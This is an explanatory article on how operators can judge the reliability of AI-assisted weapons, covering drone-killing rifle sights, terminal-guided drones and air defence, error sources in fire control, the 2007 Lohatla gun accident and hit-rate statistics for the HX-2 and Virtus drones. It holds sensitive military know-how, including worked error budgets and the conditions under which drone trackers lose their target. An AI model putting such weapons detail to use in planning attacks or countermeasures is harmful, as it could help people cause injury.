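# Reliability and trust in AI-assisted weapons: how an operator can judge a weapon that misses without explanation

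## What does an AI-assisted weapon control, and what can its operator see?

In an AI-assisted weapon, software does part of the detecting, tracking, aiming, firing or steering, while a person remains responsible for the weapon's use. The category ranges from a rifle sight that times the shot to a warship's missile system that can launch by itself once the crew has switched that mode on. Some of these weapons run neural networks, some run hand-written rules and ordinary ballistics, and many mix the two, so "AI" is a loose term for what they contain. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that people should name the particular system they mean, because a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. They also point out that weapons able to select and engage targets without further human input have existed for decades.

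More recently, ordinary soldiers have begun to carry such weapons. One Ukrainian vision module for small attack drones costs roughly $70, according to the Kyiv Independent. In October 2026 the US task force that coordinates defences against drones signed a contract worth up to $150 million for a computerised rifle sight, according to *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401* (Swagath, 2026).

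All these weapons depend on fire control, the sensors and computation that turn a target's position and motion into an aim point or a moment to fire. When a weapon misses its intended target, the operator has to judge what happened from what the weapon displayed and what they could see themselves. The amount of this information differs a good deal between a rifle sight, a guided drone and an air-defence battery.

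### Rifle sights that time the shot or supply an aim point

SMASH, from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, sits on an ordinary assault rifle. Its buyers want it mainly against small drones. It works as a plain red-dot sight until the shooter turns on the fire control, as Schogol (2025), in *Marines to field new smart scope to help shoot down small drones*, reports. From then on an engagement goes like this:

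1. Image processing picks out a possible target in the field of view, and the sight draws a box around it.
2. The shooter places the crosshairs on the object, holds down a button and lets go. Letting go sets the lock: the software now follows that one object in its picture, even if the object or the rifle moves.
3. A laser rangefinder supplies the distance. The computer works out how far the bullet will drop and where the target will be when it arrives, and the sight displays an aim point.
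4. The shooter pulls the trigger, keeps it pulled and steers the crosshairs towards the aim point. The rifle does not fire yet.
5. When the alignment is right, the mechanism frees the trigger and the rifle fires.

This sequence combines the demonstration in Cox's *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army's Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (2020) with details from the British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army's close combat soldiers* and Fiorenza's *UK procures Smash C-UAS fire-control system*, which mentions the rangefinder. Wasserbly (2023) adds that the release allows for "leading" a moving target, which means aiming ahead of it. A bullet that averages 800 metres per second takes about 0.31 seconds to cover 250 metres. In that time, a drone crossing at 15 metres per second travels 4.7 metres, so the rifle has to point that far ahead of a target perhaps 30 centimetres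 wide.

The shooter decides whether the object is a proper target, whether to lock on to it and whether to keep the trigger pulled. In *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (Schogol, 2026), a company executive likewise says that the user identifies and locks on to the target, while the system tracks its movement and synchronises the shot. The shooter can also unlock the system and fire at will. The software determines which part of the picture belongs to the target, how far away the target is, where it is going and when to fire. The shooter sees only a box and an aim point. The box shows which object the software is following, which the shooter can check by eye, but it does not show whether the range or speed estimate behind the aim point is any good.

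The maker's language can make people forget that the rifle relies on estimates. Its representative told Cox that the rifle fires "only when it's a guaranteed hit", and Smart Shooter promises "making sure you hit the target" in *It's not a standard rifle Optic*. The British Army claims only a high probability of a hit. Similarly, a US patent on a trigger-control device of this type, which gunclaims.pages.dev (2025) reproduces, describes releasing the trigger on a signal that the bullet will strike the target "with high probability". The probabilistic wording is accurate because the signal is a forecast made before the bullet leaves, and the sight cannot act on the bullet afterwards.

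The US Army's XM157 rifle sight, since renamed M157, does not control the trigger. It combines a magnifying scope with a laser rangefinder, atmospheric sensors and a ballistic computer. The Army's solicitation, which Janes quotes in *L3Harris unveils Next Generation Squad Weapon fire control system*, asked for the range to the target and an adjusted aim point to appear in the soldier's view. At a live-fire event in 2023, shooters needed little or no correction out to 300 metres. Beyond that, they pressed a button to get three dots for adjusting their aim, according to Defense News' *What's the firepower like for the Army's new rifle?*. The soldier chooses the target, holds the rifle steady and decides when to fire. The Army's product manager for the sight told reporters that the fundamentals of marksmanship stay the same.

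So the shooter's timing is always a possible cause of a miss with the XM157, but not with SMASH in its locked mode. The shooter can also miss with a correctly computed dot if the sight has shifted on the rifle. According to *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), most M250 automatic rifles with this sight did not retain zero, the alignment between sight and barrel.

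### Munitions that steer themselves at the end

A loitering munition is an armed drone that can wait over an area and is destroyed when it strikes its target. One example is Germany's HX-2, whose record in Ukraine is disputed. The HX-2's key function is terminal guidance, which steers it automatically over the last part of the flight. Ukraine's far more numerous first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by live video, increasingly have terminal guidance too.

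The pilot flies towards the area, finds an object on the screen and selects it. The software then has to find that object again in every new camera frame and steer the drone towards it. The Kyiv Independent describes the programs that do this as fairly simple machine vision. Their main attraction is that they need no radio link. Jamming usually cuts the connection near the target, but a drone that has locked on keeps flying towards it. Militarnyi's *FPV drones with autonomous guidance system emerge in Ukraine* describes a video in which the system locks on, jamming cuts the link and the drone still hits. The manufacturer TAF Drones advertised its own module with the words "Alone. Without you", as the Kyiv Post reported in June 2025.

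The pilot sees little along the way. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one intercepted recording. Early on, the screen repeatedly shows a signal-loss message. At 56 seconds a menu appears, with a status line saying that the drone is awaiting confirmation of the target. By 1:02 the drone has a lock. The pilot can see that there is a lock, but not how narrowly the software selected that patch of the picture over, say, a bush beside it. If the link then fails, the pilot loses the picture just as the software takes over all of the steering. The camera is destroyed with the munition, so nobody can examine it afterwards either.

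People still make most of the decisions. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in 2025 that drones with machine-learned guidance need an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no one has fielded a drone that does the whole job on its own, from goal to strike, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

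Wood and colleagues distinguish between two uses of autonomy in munitions. In some munitions, it is a fallback for a lost connection, and the operator has already chosen one particular object. Others make the final selection themselves, within limits that people set before launch. An anti-ship missile, for example, may pick one vessel out of a group, and its operator may never have seen the ship it struck. The intended target is then a description, such as a class of ship in a given stretch of sea, and whether the missile missed depends on how well people wrote that description.

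### Air-defence systems that classify and recommend

In air-defence systems such as the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, software uses repeated radar returns to build a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and course. It then classifies the object as an aircraft or a missile, and as friendly, hostile or unknown. The classification draws on speed, height, flight path and IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system by which friendly aircraft answer a coded question. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not answer, so the lack of a reply alone does not prove that an aircraft is hostile. The software ranks the threats, calculates whether an interceptor could reach each one in time and recommends launches.

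How much the crew decides depends on the mode. In semi-automatic operation, someone has to approve each launch. In automatic operation, the system fires at any track that meets criteria the crew entered earlier, unless a crew member stops it. The crew then mostly makes its decisions beforehand, when it chooses the mode and criteria. One reason to allow this is that an incoming missile can leave the crew only seconds to respond.

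An air-defence operator's display shows symbols on a map, with figures for height and speed. A SMASH shooter can look past the box at the drone itself, and an FPV pilot has video until the link drops, but an air-defence operator normally can't see the target either directly or on video. The symbol for a hostile missile shows how the software has classified the track, and an operator who doubts it must check the figures, consult other radars or ask someone over the radio. After a launch the track either continues or vanishes, and a vanished track can mean that the target was destroyed or that the radar lost it.

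### Correct control and a good outcome

Correct control of a shot is easy to confuse with a hit. Control is correct if the lock stayed on the chosen object, the range and speed estimates were within the error that the specification allows, and the release or steering followed properly from them. Correct control raises the hit probability, the share of shots expected to strike the target under stated conditions, but wind, small differences between cartridges and the target's movements also affect whether a shot hits.

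The drone in the earlier example is crossing at 15 metres per second, 250 metres away. If it accelerates or brakes hard (10 metres per second squared) at the instant of firing, it ends up about half a metre from where any sight could have predicted. If the sight underestimates the drone's speed by 1.5 metres per second, the bullet arrives about half a metre too far back. These two events can produce all four combinations of control and outcome.

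| Control | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Hit | The speed estimate is good, the drone flies on steadily and the bullet strikes it. |
| Right | Miss | The estimate is good, but the drone accelerates as the rifle fires; the bullet passes half a metre behind. |
| Wrong | Miss | The estimate is too low and the drone flies on steadily; the bullet passes half a metre behind. |
| Wrong | Hit | The estimate is too low, but the drone brakes as the rifle fires and the bullet meets it. |

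In both misses, the shooter saw a box and an aim point, felt the rifle fire and watched the drone fly on. Even a high-speed camera that recorded the bullet's path relative to the drone would show the same half-metre miss. To tell the two cases apart, someone needs to know both the speed the software assumed at the moment of release and the drone's actual speed at that moment.

A miss is some evidence that the control was at fault, but how much depends on how often shots hit when the control is correct. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the control is wrong in 100 of 1,000 shots, and that shots hit 70 per cent of the time under correct control and 20 per cent under wrong control. Correct control then produces 270 misses and wrong control 80, so a miss raises the chance that the control was at fault from 10 per cent to 23 per cent, and bad luck is still the more likely explanation. If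 shots instead hit 95 per cent of the time under correct control, it produces only 45 misses, and the chance of a fault after a miss is 64 per cent. The shooter experiences the same miss in both cases but should draw opposite conclusions, whereas a shooter who takes "guaranteed hit" literally will blame the software for every miss.

Hits are suspect too, because in this example 20 of the 100 faulty shots strike the target anyway, and nobody has any reason to investigate them.

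For air defence, the two questions need to be split further, by function. An interceptor could fly accurately into a friendly airliner that the software had classified as a missile. The tracking and guidance would have been correct but the classification wrong, so an investigator would have to ask whether the control worked for each function separately.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

The usual vocabulary for describing operators' trust in a weapon comes from *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See. The review treats trust as an attitude, a person's belief that an agent (which may be a machine) will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. For a weapon, trust is the operator's belief that the system will do its task in an uncertain situation.

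Reliance is what the operator does with the system, and it can differ from trust, which is an attitude. A soldier may tell an interviewer that the sight is excellent and then unlock it to fire at will whenever a drone comes close. Another may think poorly of the sight but use it every time, because an unaided rifle offers even worse odds against a drone. Measuring reliance therefore requires observing what soldiers do, because a questionnaire measures only their attitude.

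Some writers object to using the word "trust" for machines. Balis and O'Neill (2022) explain in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, that trust in the classical sense includes a belief in the other party's goodwill, and present systems have no will. They still use the word, but require only positive expectations of the system's behaviour. In their account, most definitions of trust include vulnerability, because trust is only needed where there is risk. They add that the trusted party usually includes the people who supply the system. In the case of the rifle sight, a soldier who waits for SMASH to free the trigger is also trusting the manufacturer's account of what the release means.

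Calibrated trust, the third term from Lee and See, is trust that matches how reliable the system is under the conditions at hand. An operator with too much trust relies on the system where it fails, and one with too little doesn't use it where it would help. Smart Shooter gives the range of SMASH against low-flying drones as 250 metres by day and 100 metres at night, according to Fiorenza. A soldier who trusts the sight equally at 200 metres by day and at night has misjudged it in at least one of those conditions, regardless of how many drones the soldier has shot down by day.

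## Which parts of the weapon can cause a miss?

A shot works only if every step in a series goes right. *Missing targets*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, expresses this for small arms as the product of the probabilities of detecting, identifying, hitting and defeating the target. In an AI-assisted weapon, hitting the target alone requires a lock, a range, a speed estimate, a calculation and more. Shots can fail often even when each step is reliable. If ten independent steps each go right 95 per cent of the time, all ten go right in only about 60 per cent of shots.

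### One shot from sensor to impact

Suppose a soldier with a locking rifle sight fires at a drone that is 200 metres away and crossing at 15 metres per second. The bullet again averages 800 metres per second, so it takes 0.25 seconds to arrive, and the rifle has to point 3.75 metres ahead of the drone.

The software first has to detect the drone. If it doesn't, no box appears and the shooter has nothing to lock on to. A shooter who can see the drone recognises this failure at once, but an air-defence operator looking at symbols may have no sign that one is missing. The lock then has to stay roughly on the middle of the drone. If the software follows the tip of a rotor arm 15 centimetres from the centre, the shot also moves by 15 centimetres.

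The rangefinder can also cause a miss. In *An Introduction to the Sources of Delivery Error for Direct-Fire Ballistic Projectiles*, a catalogue of small-arms errors, Luke Strohm of the US Army Research Laboratory (2013) writes that laser rangefinders are inherently very accurate but do badly in poor atmospheric conditions, or when the beam spills past the target on to something else. A drone 30 centimetres wide is a very small target for a beam at 200 metres. If the drone is stationary, a wrong range sends the bullet high or low. If it is crossing, the bullet can also pass ahead of it or behind it, because the camera measures only the drone's angular speed and the computer multiplies that by the range to get its actual speed. If the rangefinder reads 180 metres instead of 200, the bullet passes about 37 centimetres behind the drone and only 3 centimetres low.

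The speed estimate can also be wrong on its own, for example because the software did not fully subtract the rifle's swing from the drone's apparent motion. An estimate 10 per cent too low (13.5 metres per second) puts the bullet 0.375 metres behind the drone.

The ballistic calculation needs correct figures for the cartridge and the air, and must allow for the delay between the camera taking a picture and the bullet leaving the barrel. If the program ignores a delay of 25 milliseconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 0.375 metres further than the program assumes. An error in the rangefinder, the speed estimate or the timing can produce the same miss.

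The sight can also lose its zero, and Strohm notes that handling and vibration can cause this without the shooter knowing. A shift of one milliradian (about a seventeenth of a degree) moves the shot 20 centimetres at this distance. Cartridges also differ slightly in mass, shape and propellant, and their temperature changes how fast the bullet leaves the barrel. If the bullets from one batch fly 2.5 per cent below the speed the computer uses, they pass about 10 centimetres behind the drone.

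The operator can cause a miss by locking on to the wrong object, steering the crosshairs badly, holding the rifle tilted or, with an unlocked sight, mistiming the shot.

Unlike a rifle, a piloted munition needs a communications link. If the video reaches the pilot 0.2 seconds late, a vehicle driving at 10 metres per second is two metres ahead of where it appears on the screen, and the pilot may mark empty road as the target. Distance, terrain, a broken part or enemy jamming can also cut the link completely.

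Finally, the drone can accelerate as the rifle fires. The same hard manoeuvre that caused an error of half a metre at 250 metres causes an error of 0.31 metres here, because the bullet's flight is shorter.

### What a small error does to the hit probability

Thirty-seven centimetres sounds like a near miss, but whether it matters depends on how large the target is and how widely the shots scatter. The standard formula appears in the teaching notes of Alan Washburn of the US Naval Postgraduate School. If the shots scatter equally in all directions around the centre of a round target, writes Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, the chance of a hit is

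P = 1 − exp(−R²/2σ²)

Here R is the target's radius and σ is the standard deviation of the scatter in any one direction, so about 68 per cent of shots land within σ to the left or right of the centre. If R is 0.15 metres for the drone and σ is 0.10 metres for the rifle, then R²/2σ² is 0.0225/0.02, or 1.125, and P is 67.5 per cent.

If the software underestimates the speed by 10 per cent, the scatter stays the same, but its centre lies 37.5 centimetres behind the drone. The drone's nearest edge is 22.5 centimetres from that centre, more than twice σ. As Washburn points out, no simple formula covers this case, so people integrate numerically or use tables such as those Germond condensed for the research institute RAND in *The Circular Coverage Function* (1950). The probability of a hit is about 0.7 per cent, so the rifle would hit about 7 times in 1,000 shots instead of 675.

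Smaller errors reduce the hit probability less. A speed error of 2 per cent lowers it to 58 per cent, and one of 5 per cent lowers it to 24 per cent. The one-milliradian sight misalignment alone lowers it to about 21 per cent.

A rifle with twice the scatter would hit more often here. With the same 10 per cent speed error, about 5 per cent of its shots would hit, because a few would land far enough from the aim point to strike the drone. Strohm calls this the plight of the sniper, whose shots land close together but can all miss because of a shared error.

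These figures treat the drone as a solid disc, though a quadcopter isn't one. Washburn also warns that people apply the formula even when shots scatter much more widely in one direction than in another. The formula is useful for showing how steeply the odds of a hit fall, but less useful for predicting how often a real weapon will hit.

### Offset, scatter and gross errors

A constant offset moves every shot by the same amount in the same direction and leaves a tight group in the wrong place. Random scatter leaves a loose group around the right place. An isolated gross error leaves a normal group plus one shot far from it, perhaps because the rangefinder measured the distance to a tree or the target lock jumped to a bird.

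| Cause | What it usually looks like over several shots |
|---|---|
| Undetected target | No box and no computed shot |
| Lock on the wrong object | A gross error; the shots group around the other object |
| Range reads short | Shots behind a crossing target; slightly low on a hovering one |
| Speed estimate too low | Shots behind a crossing target, and further behind at longer range; no effect on a hovering one |
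| Uncorrected delay | Shots behind a crossing target by the same distance at every range |
| Sight and barrel misaligned | The same angular offset on every target, moving or not |
| Ammunition | Scatter; a slow batch also gives an offset |
| Operator's aim | Mostly scatter, which varies with training, stress and time to aim |
| Late video from a munition | An aim point that trails a moving target |
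| Target manoeuvre | Misses when the target turns or changes speed, few when it flies steadily |

Strohm separates fixed biases, which are built into the weapon's design, from variable ones, such as the error from a misjudged wind, which stay the same during one engagement and change before the next. Several misses in a row may therefore have one cause. In the worked example, three independent shots with correct control would all miss about 3 per cent of the time. If all three shared the 10 per cent speed error, they would all miss about 98 per cent of the time.

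Shooters are tempted to correct for scatter even when their aim needs no correction. Strohm mentions that adjusting after every shot can backfire when the scatter is much larger than the offset, and calls this "chasing your tail". If a shooter with no offset corrects the aim after each shot by the full distance of the miss, each shot's random error is added to the next one's. This makes the scatter about 1.4 times as wide and lowers the hit probability from 67 to 43 per cent. The shooter would naturally conclude that the weapon is faulty, although the adjustments caused the extra misses.

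Gross errors need separate treatment because the bell curve gives them almost no probability. With σ at 10 centimetres, a shot should land more than half a metre from the centre about four times in a million, so a shot three metres out almost certainly has some other cause. Averaging would hide that shot. If nine shots are well centred and one lands three metres to the left, their average is 30 centimetres to the left, which looks like a misaligned sight.

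All this assumes that somebody knows where the shots went. Holes in a paper target can be measured, but a bullet that misses a drone leaves no mark. A tracer round or a spotter may show that the bullet passed behind the drone, but probably not whether it missed by 20 centimetres or 40.

### When the software has learned to see

Many of these weapons find and follow targets with learned perception, which is software trained on example images rather than given rules for what a drone looks like. This software can fail even when no part of the weapon is broken.

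A tracker searches each new camera frame for the patch that best matches the target's stored appearance and expected position. When a bird crosses in front of a drone, the bird may briefly match better, and the tracking box then moves to it. Many trackers also update the stored appearance, so the bird replaces the drone as the reference. The weapon can then miss the drone even if its range, speed and ballistic calculation are all correct for the bird.

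*Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026) presents a tracker built to resist such mix-ups, but still reports cases of "incorrect but visually plausible localization" when several drone-like objects or similar background patterns are in view. A shooter may not notice this error, because a box on a distant speck looks much the same whichever speck it is. The tracker also had trouble when a drone left the picture for a long time or returned in an unexpected place, because its stored appearance and position were out of date. The paper treats these as remaining limits, not systematic failures. Birds are also a common problem, and *SimD3* (2026) describes a synthetic training set that includes them as deliberate distractors. The resulting detector did better than its baseline on unfamiliar real footage but still failed on drones that filled very few pixels.

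Unfamiliar conditions can also make the software recognise less or raise false alarms. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) measured this with simulated fog. On a standard detection score from 0 to 1, the ordinary detector scored 0.528 for small drones in clear air, 0.251 in the lightest fog and 0.021 in the thickest. Training on foggy pictures raised the light-fog score to 0.415 but lowered the clear-air score to 0.448. If an army adopts the fog-trained version, its soldiers may well notice that the detector is somewhat worse in clear air without knowing why.

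A detector can also make mistakes when it is used with a camera it wasn't trained on. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared detectors across several collections of heat-camera footage. On one collection, the false-discovery rate, the share of detections that were wrong, was 3 per cent for a detector trained on that collection and 76 per cent for one trained elsewhere. Recording and labelling faults in the data caused part of the problem. Even so, a good score on one camera is weak evidence that a detector will work well on another.

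A self-test would find nothing wrong in any of these cases. It can confirm that the camera delivers a picture, the laser fires and the processor solves a stored problem correctly, but it normally has no independent way to confirm that the object in the box is a drone. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) draw roughly this contrast between mechanical systems, which "typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways", and AI, whose failures depend on context. They argue that a target recogniser that passes its tests in clear weather may fail in fog, so a single field demonstration proves little. The contrast is useful for design, but people may still not recognise a mechanical failure when they see one.

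### The Lohatla accident

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005, a computerised anti-aircraft gun with two 35 mm barrels, killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The defence minister told parliament that eight such guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). The crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they aimed each gun and then clamped its barrels in position. The computerised safety boundaries were part of the electric mode, which the crews were not using.

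The gun on the far right had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the row, injuring another 15 people.

Even the length of the burst is unclear. Lekota's published statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the same speech but gives the time as an eighth of a second. That would require at least 120 rounds a second from one barrel, far more than any gun of this kind can fire. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds.

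People suspected the software within days. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported on 16 October that the defence force was looking into a possible software glitch, although the force's spokesman assumed a mechanical problem. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for the air-defence artillery in the 1990s, could not believe that the cause was purely mechanical. Young remembered seeing a gun go out of control several times in trials and had heard that Oerlikon had warned against making the guns fully automatic. The defence commentator Helmoed-Römer Heitman said that if a computer error was to blame, the reason "might never be found".

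The suspicion was reasonable, but it rested on old trials and on what people had told Young. The opposing theory had no better support. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's suggested that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning. ITWeb wrote that by the following month most observers had discounted the software theory, although the military had still not announced a cause. According to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007), a soldiers' union said in December that the police ballistics report pointed to a mechanical malfunction, and the union blamed the gun's age and maintenance.

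Lekota announced the findings of the official board of inquiry on 25 January 2008. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that the board found a broken connection between the "hand-motor actuator" selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun sideways. Engelbrecht reports that the board and the police ruled out a software glitch and human negligence. The lever's name suggests that it switches the gun between turning by hand and turning by motor. If so, the lever could have stood at "hand" after the break while the motor was still connected, and the crew would have had no reason to doubt it.

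The board had more evidence of a mechanical fault than the broken part itself, which the accident could have broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and a pin had also failed on a gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure. So this was a repeatable mechanical fault, much as Browne and Bailey would expect, but nobody had told the soldiers at Lohatla about the pattern, so they could not benefit from it.

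O'Halloran was right that the cause was mechanical, but blamed a jammed shell instead of a sheared pin. Someone acting on that theory would have checked the ammunition and left the sheared pins in the other guns.

The sheared pins cannot be the whole explanation either, because at least nine other guns also had them and Lekota mentioned no similar accident with any of those guns. Young, who had first suspected the software, now argued that the gun lacked end-stops, mechanical blocks that should have kept it from turning outside its permitted arc and cut off its power. Young considered their absence negligent. The opposition politician Pieter Groenewald also asked about the static pins that limit the firing area, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*.

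Groenewald was still trying to get the inquiry report from a later minister at the time. Lekota's spokesman had already said the whole report was unlikely to be released, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). In his public summary, Lekota identified a broken part and gave the number of sheared pins, but outsiders could not check how the board's engineers had ruled out the software.

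## How many misses show that something is wrong?

The board that investigated the Lohatla accident had a broken part to examine, but an operator usually has only a count of hits and misses. The HX-2, a German loitering munition, shows how much an operator can learn from such a count. Its customers, the press and its maker, the Munich company Helsing, have reported scores from both trials and the front, and the scores differ widely.

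### Three scores for one drone

In October 2025 the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, compared loitering munitions at the Munster training area. Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* cites press reports that the HX-2 hit its target in all 17 launches there. DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) also reports 17 successful flights.

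The 17 hits more likely happened at Munster, in Germany, than in Kenya, although the Bundeswehr has not published the test record. The Jerusalem Post, retelling a Financial Times article, gives the HX-2 five hits in the German session and seems to place the 17 at a British Army exercise in Kenya. But *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya* (Molinelli, 2025) reports only 15 launches there, too few for 17 hits.

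The Ukrainian score is much lower. The HX-2 reached its target in five of 14 evaluated missions, according to internal German defence ministry data seen by Politico, whose article ECCI reproduces in *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). Die Welt reported the same result from a Ukrainian document sent to the ministry, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*.

In spring 2026, US soldiers flew the HX-2 strike drone in Lithuania during Project Flytrap, an exercise for testing drones and defences against them. They scored 15 hits and two near misses in 17 engagements, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026). Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* reports that the drone tracked its targets under electronic-warfare conditions.

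### What each count supports

The Munster score of 17 hits in 17 launches is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 84 per cent. If every launch has the same chance p of a hit, and no launch affects another, the chance of 17 hits in a row is p¹⁷. That chance is about one in six if the true rate is 90 per cent, and about one in 20 if it is 84 per cent. One in 20 is the conventional cutoff for judging a rate too low to explain the result.

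For a mixed result, the chance of exactly k hits in n shots is

P(k) = C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n,k) is the number of different orders in which k hits can fall among n shots. A 95 per cent interval contains the hit rates that would not make the observed count too surprising. For the Ukrainian missions, the lower end is the rate at which five or more hits in 14 would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time (13 per cent). The upper end is the rate at which five or fewer would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time (65 per cent).

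| HX-2 series | Hits | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munster, October 2025 | 17 of 17 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 5 of 14 | 36% | 13–65% |
| Lithuania, spring 2026 | 15 of 17 | 88% | 64–99% |

(The table gives 80 per cent for Munster instead of 84 because it allows 2.5 per cent for error at each end, while the earlier figure puts all 5 per cent at the low end.)

Helsing told Politico that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for reliable conclusions about their performance in battle. The company is right that this sample is too small to establish the drone's hit rate. A rate of 13 per cent would make the HX-2 nearly useless, while 65 per cent might be quite good for a weapon flying dozens of kilometres into defended territory. But Helsing cites its trial results from the Munster series, which had only three more launches.

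A sample too small to measure a rate can still be large enough to show that two rates differ. If the true hit rate in Ukraine had been 84 per cent, the lowest rate comfortably consistent with the Munster results, five or fewer hits in 14 would occur about once in 16,000 series. This calculation treats the 84 per cent as known, which it isn't, but comparing the two series directly avoids that assumption. Together they contain 22 hits and nine misses. If the drone had the same hit rate in both places, all nine misses would fall among the Ukrainian missions about once in 10,000 times.

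The conclusion depends on the disputed German count. If the HX-2 flew only five times at Munster and hit five times, the same comparison gives a probability of about one in 46, which is suggestive but no longer overwhelming. The Lithuanian series also supports the conclusion. It had 15 hits in 17 flights against Ukraine's five in 14, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about once in 290 times. The Lithuanian and Munster results are consistent with each other, because if the hit rate was the same in both, both misses would fall in the Lithuanian series about one time in four.

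### Why the front differed from the trials

These calculations cannot show the reason for the difference. According to the ministry data that Politico saw, most failures came from technical problems, namely unstable video transmission, limits in target acquisition and "rigid sensor systems". Militarnyi's summary of Die Welt lists rigid touch control instead of rigid sensor systems, and adds that it forced operators into risky manoeuvres during flight. The two phrases are probably translations of the same complaint. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine*, however, blames Russian jamming for the same 36 per cent. The accounts may differ less than they seem to, since jamming can make a video link unstable.

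Bloomberg reported further problems from a German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025. Only 25 per cent of the HX-2s could launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, according to the Kyiv Post's summary. Militarnyi adds that three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical faults in the catapult. According to the presentation, the drones also lacked components for three promised AI functions: terminal guidance, mid-flight guidance and visual target acquisition.

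If the presentation was right about the missing functions, and if the 14 missions used drones like these, then the weapons tested in Ukraine and Munster were different, despite sharing a name. A buyer could learn little from the low score about how well the terminal guidance works, because the drones would not have had any. The functions were apparently present later. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian commander describes an HX-2 that finds targets itself and flies on autonomously once the pilot has confirmed one.

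Helsing disputes much of this. Kutielieva and Balachuk report in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* that the company told Bloomberg it did not know of the presentation and rejected the claim that many HX-2s failed on take-off. It called the hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" but said it was too early to draw conclusions. Chomsky reports in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* that, according to the company, more than six Ukrainian units had made concrete requests for the drone, and the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. A ministry spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

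Requests from units suggest that some soldiers find the HX-2 useful, but a unit might want a weapon that hits 40 per cent of the time if it reaches targets that nothing else can. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports roughly this reason from an industry source, who said the drone can strike near Donetsk, where Russia jams the satellite link that other drones need.

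The same source said that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. Helsing had told DW, whose article appeared in July 2026, that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to allow a basic assessment. Both statements could be true if most of the flights came later or took place away from the front, but they are hard to reconcile. A thousand recorded missions would be enough to estimate the hit rate to within about three percentage points, which would answer the objection that the sample is too small. But the reported hit rates are percentages without counts. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* reports that soldiers of the 59th Brigade put the rate at about 80 per cent, and Helsing told Rozouvan of a "100% strike rate" over three weeks of trials in Portugal.

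### Virtus

By contrast, the rival drone Virtus, made by the Berlin company Stark, missed on both launches in Kenya in October 2025 and on both in Germany, according to The Jerusalem Post. If its true hit rate were 90 per cent, four misses in four attempts would occur once in 10,000 such series. But the 95 per cent interval for its hit rate runs from zero to 60 per cent, so four misses do not rule out a drone that hits half the time.

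The size of one miss is more informative than the number of misses. DroneXL reports that a Virtus at Munster missed by more than 150 metres and crashed into woodland, which is a gross error rather than scatter. It would count the same as a half-metre miss in a table of hits and misses.

In December 2025 the Bundeswehr's most senior officer, General Carsten Breuer, put the probability of destroying a target above 90 per cent for both drones, as Kohanets and Frolova report. This could be consistent with the October results, because Stark may have fixed its drone since then or Breuer may have been describing different flights. A developer who changes the weapon after each failure starts a new sample every time, and Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* quotes a source who says the German and British versions are still being adapted. Breuer did not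 give the number of shots. To show a hit rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a drone has to hit 29 times without a miss, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

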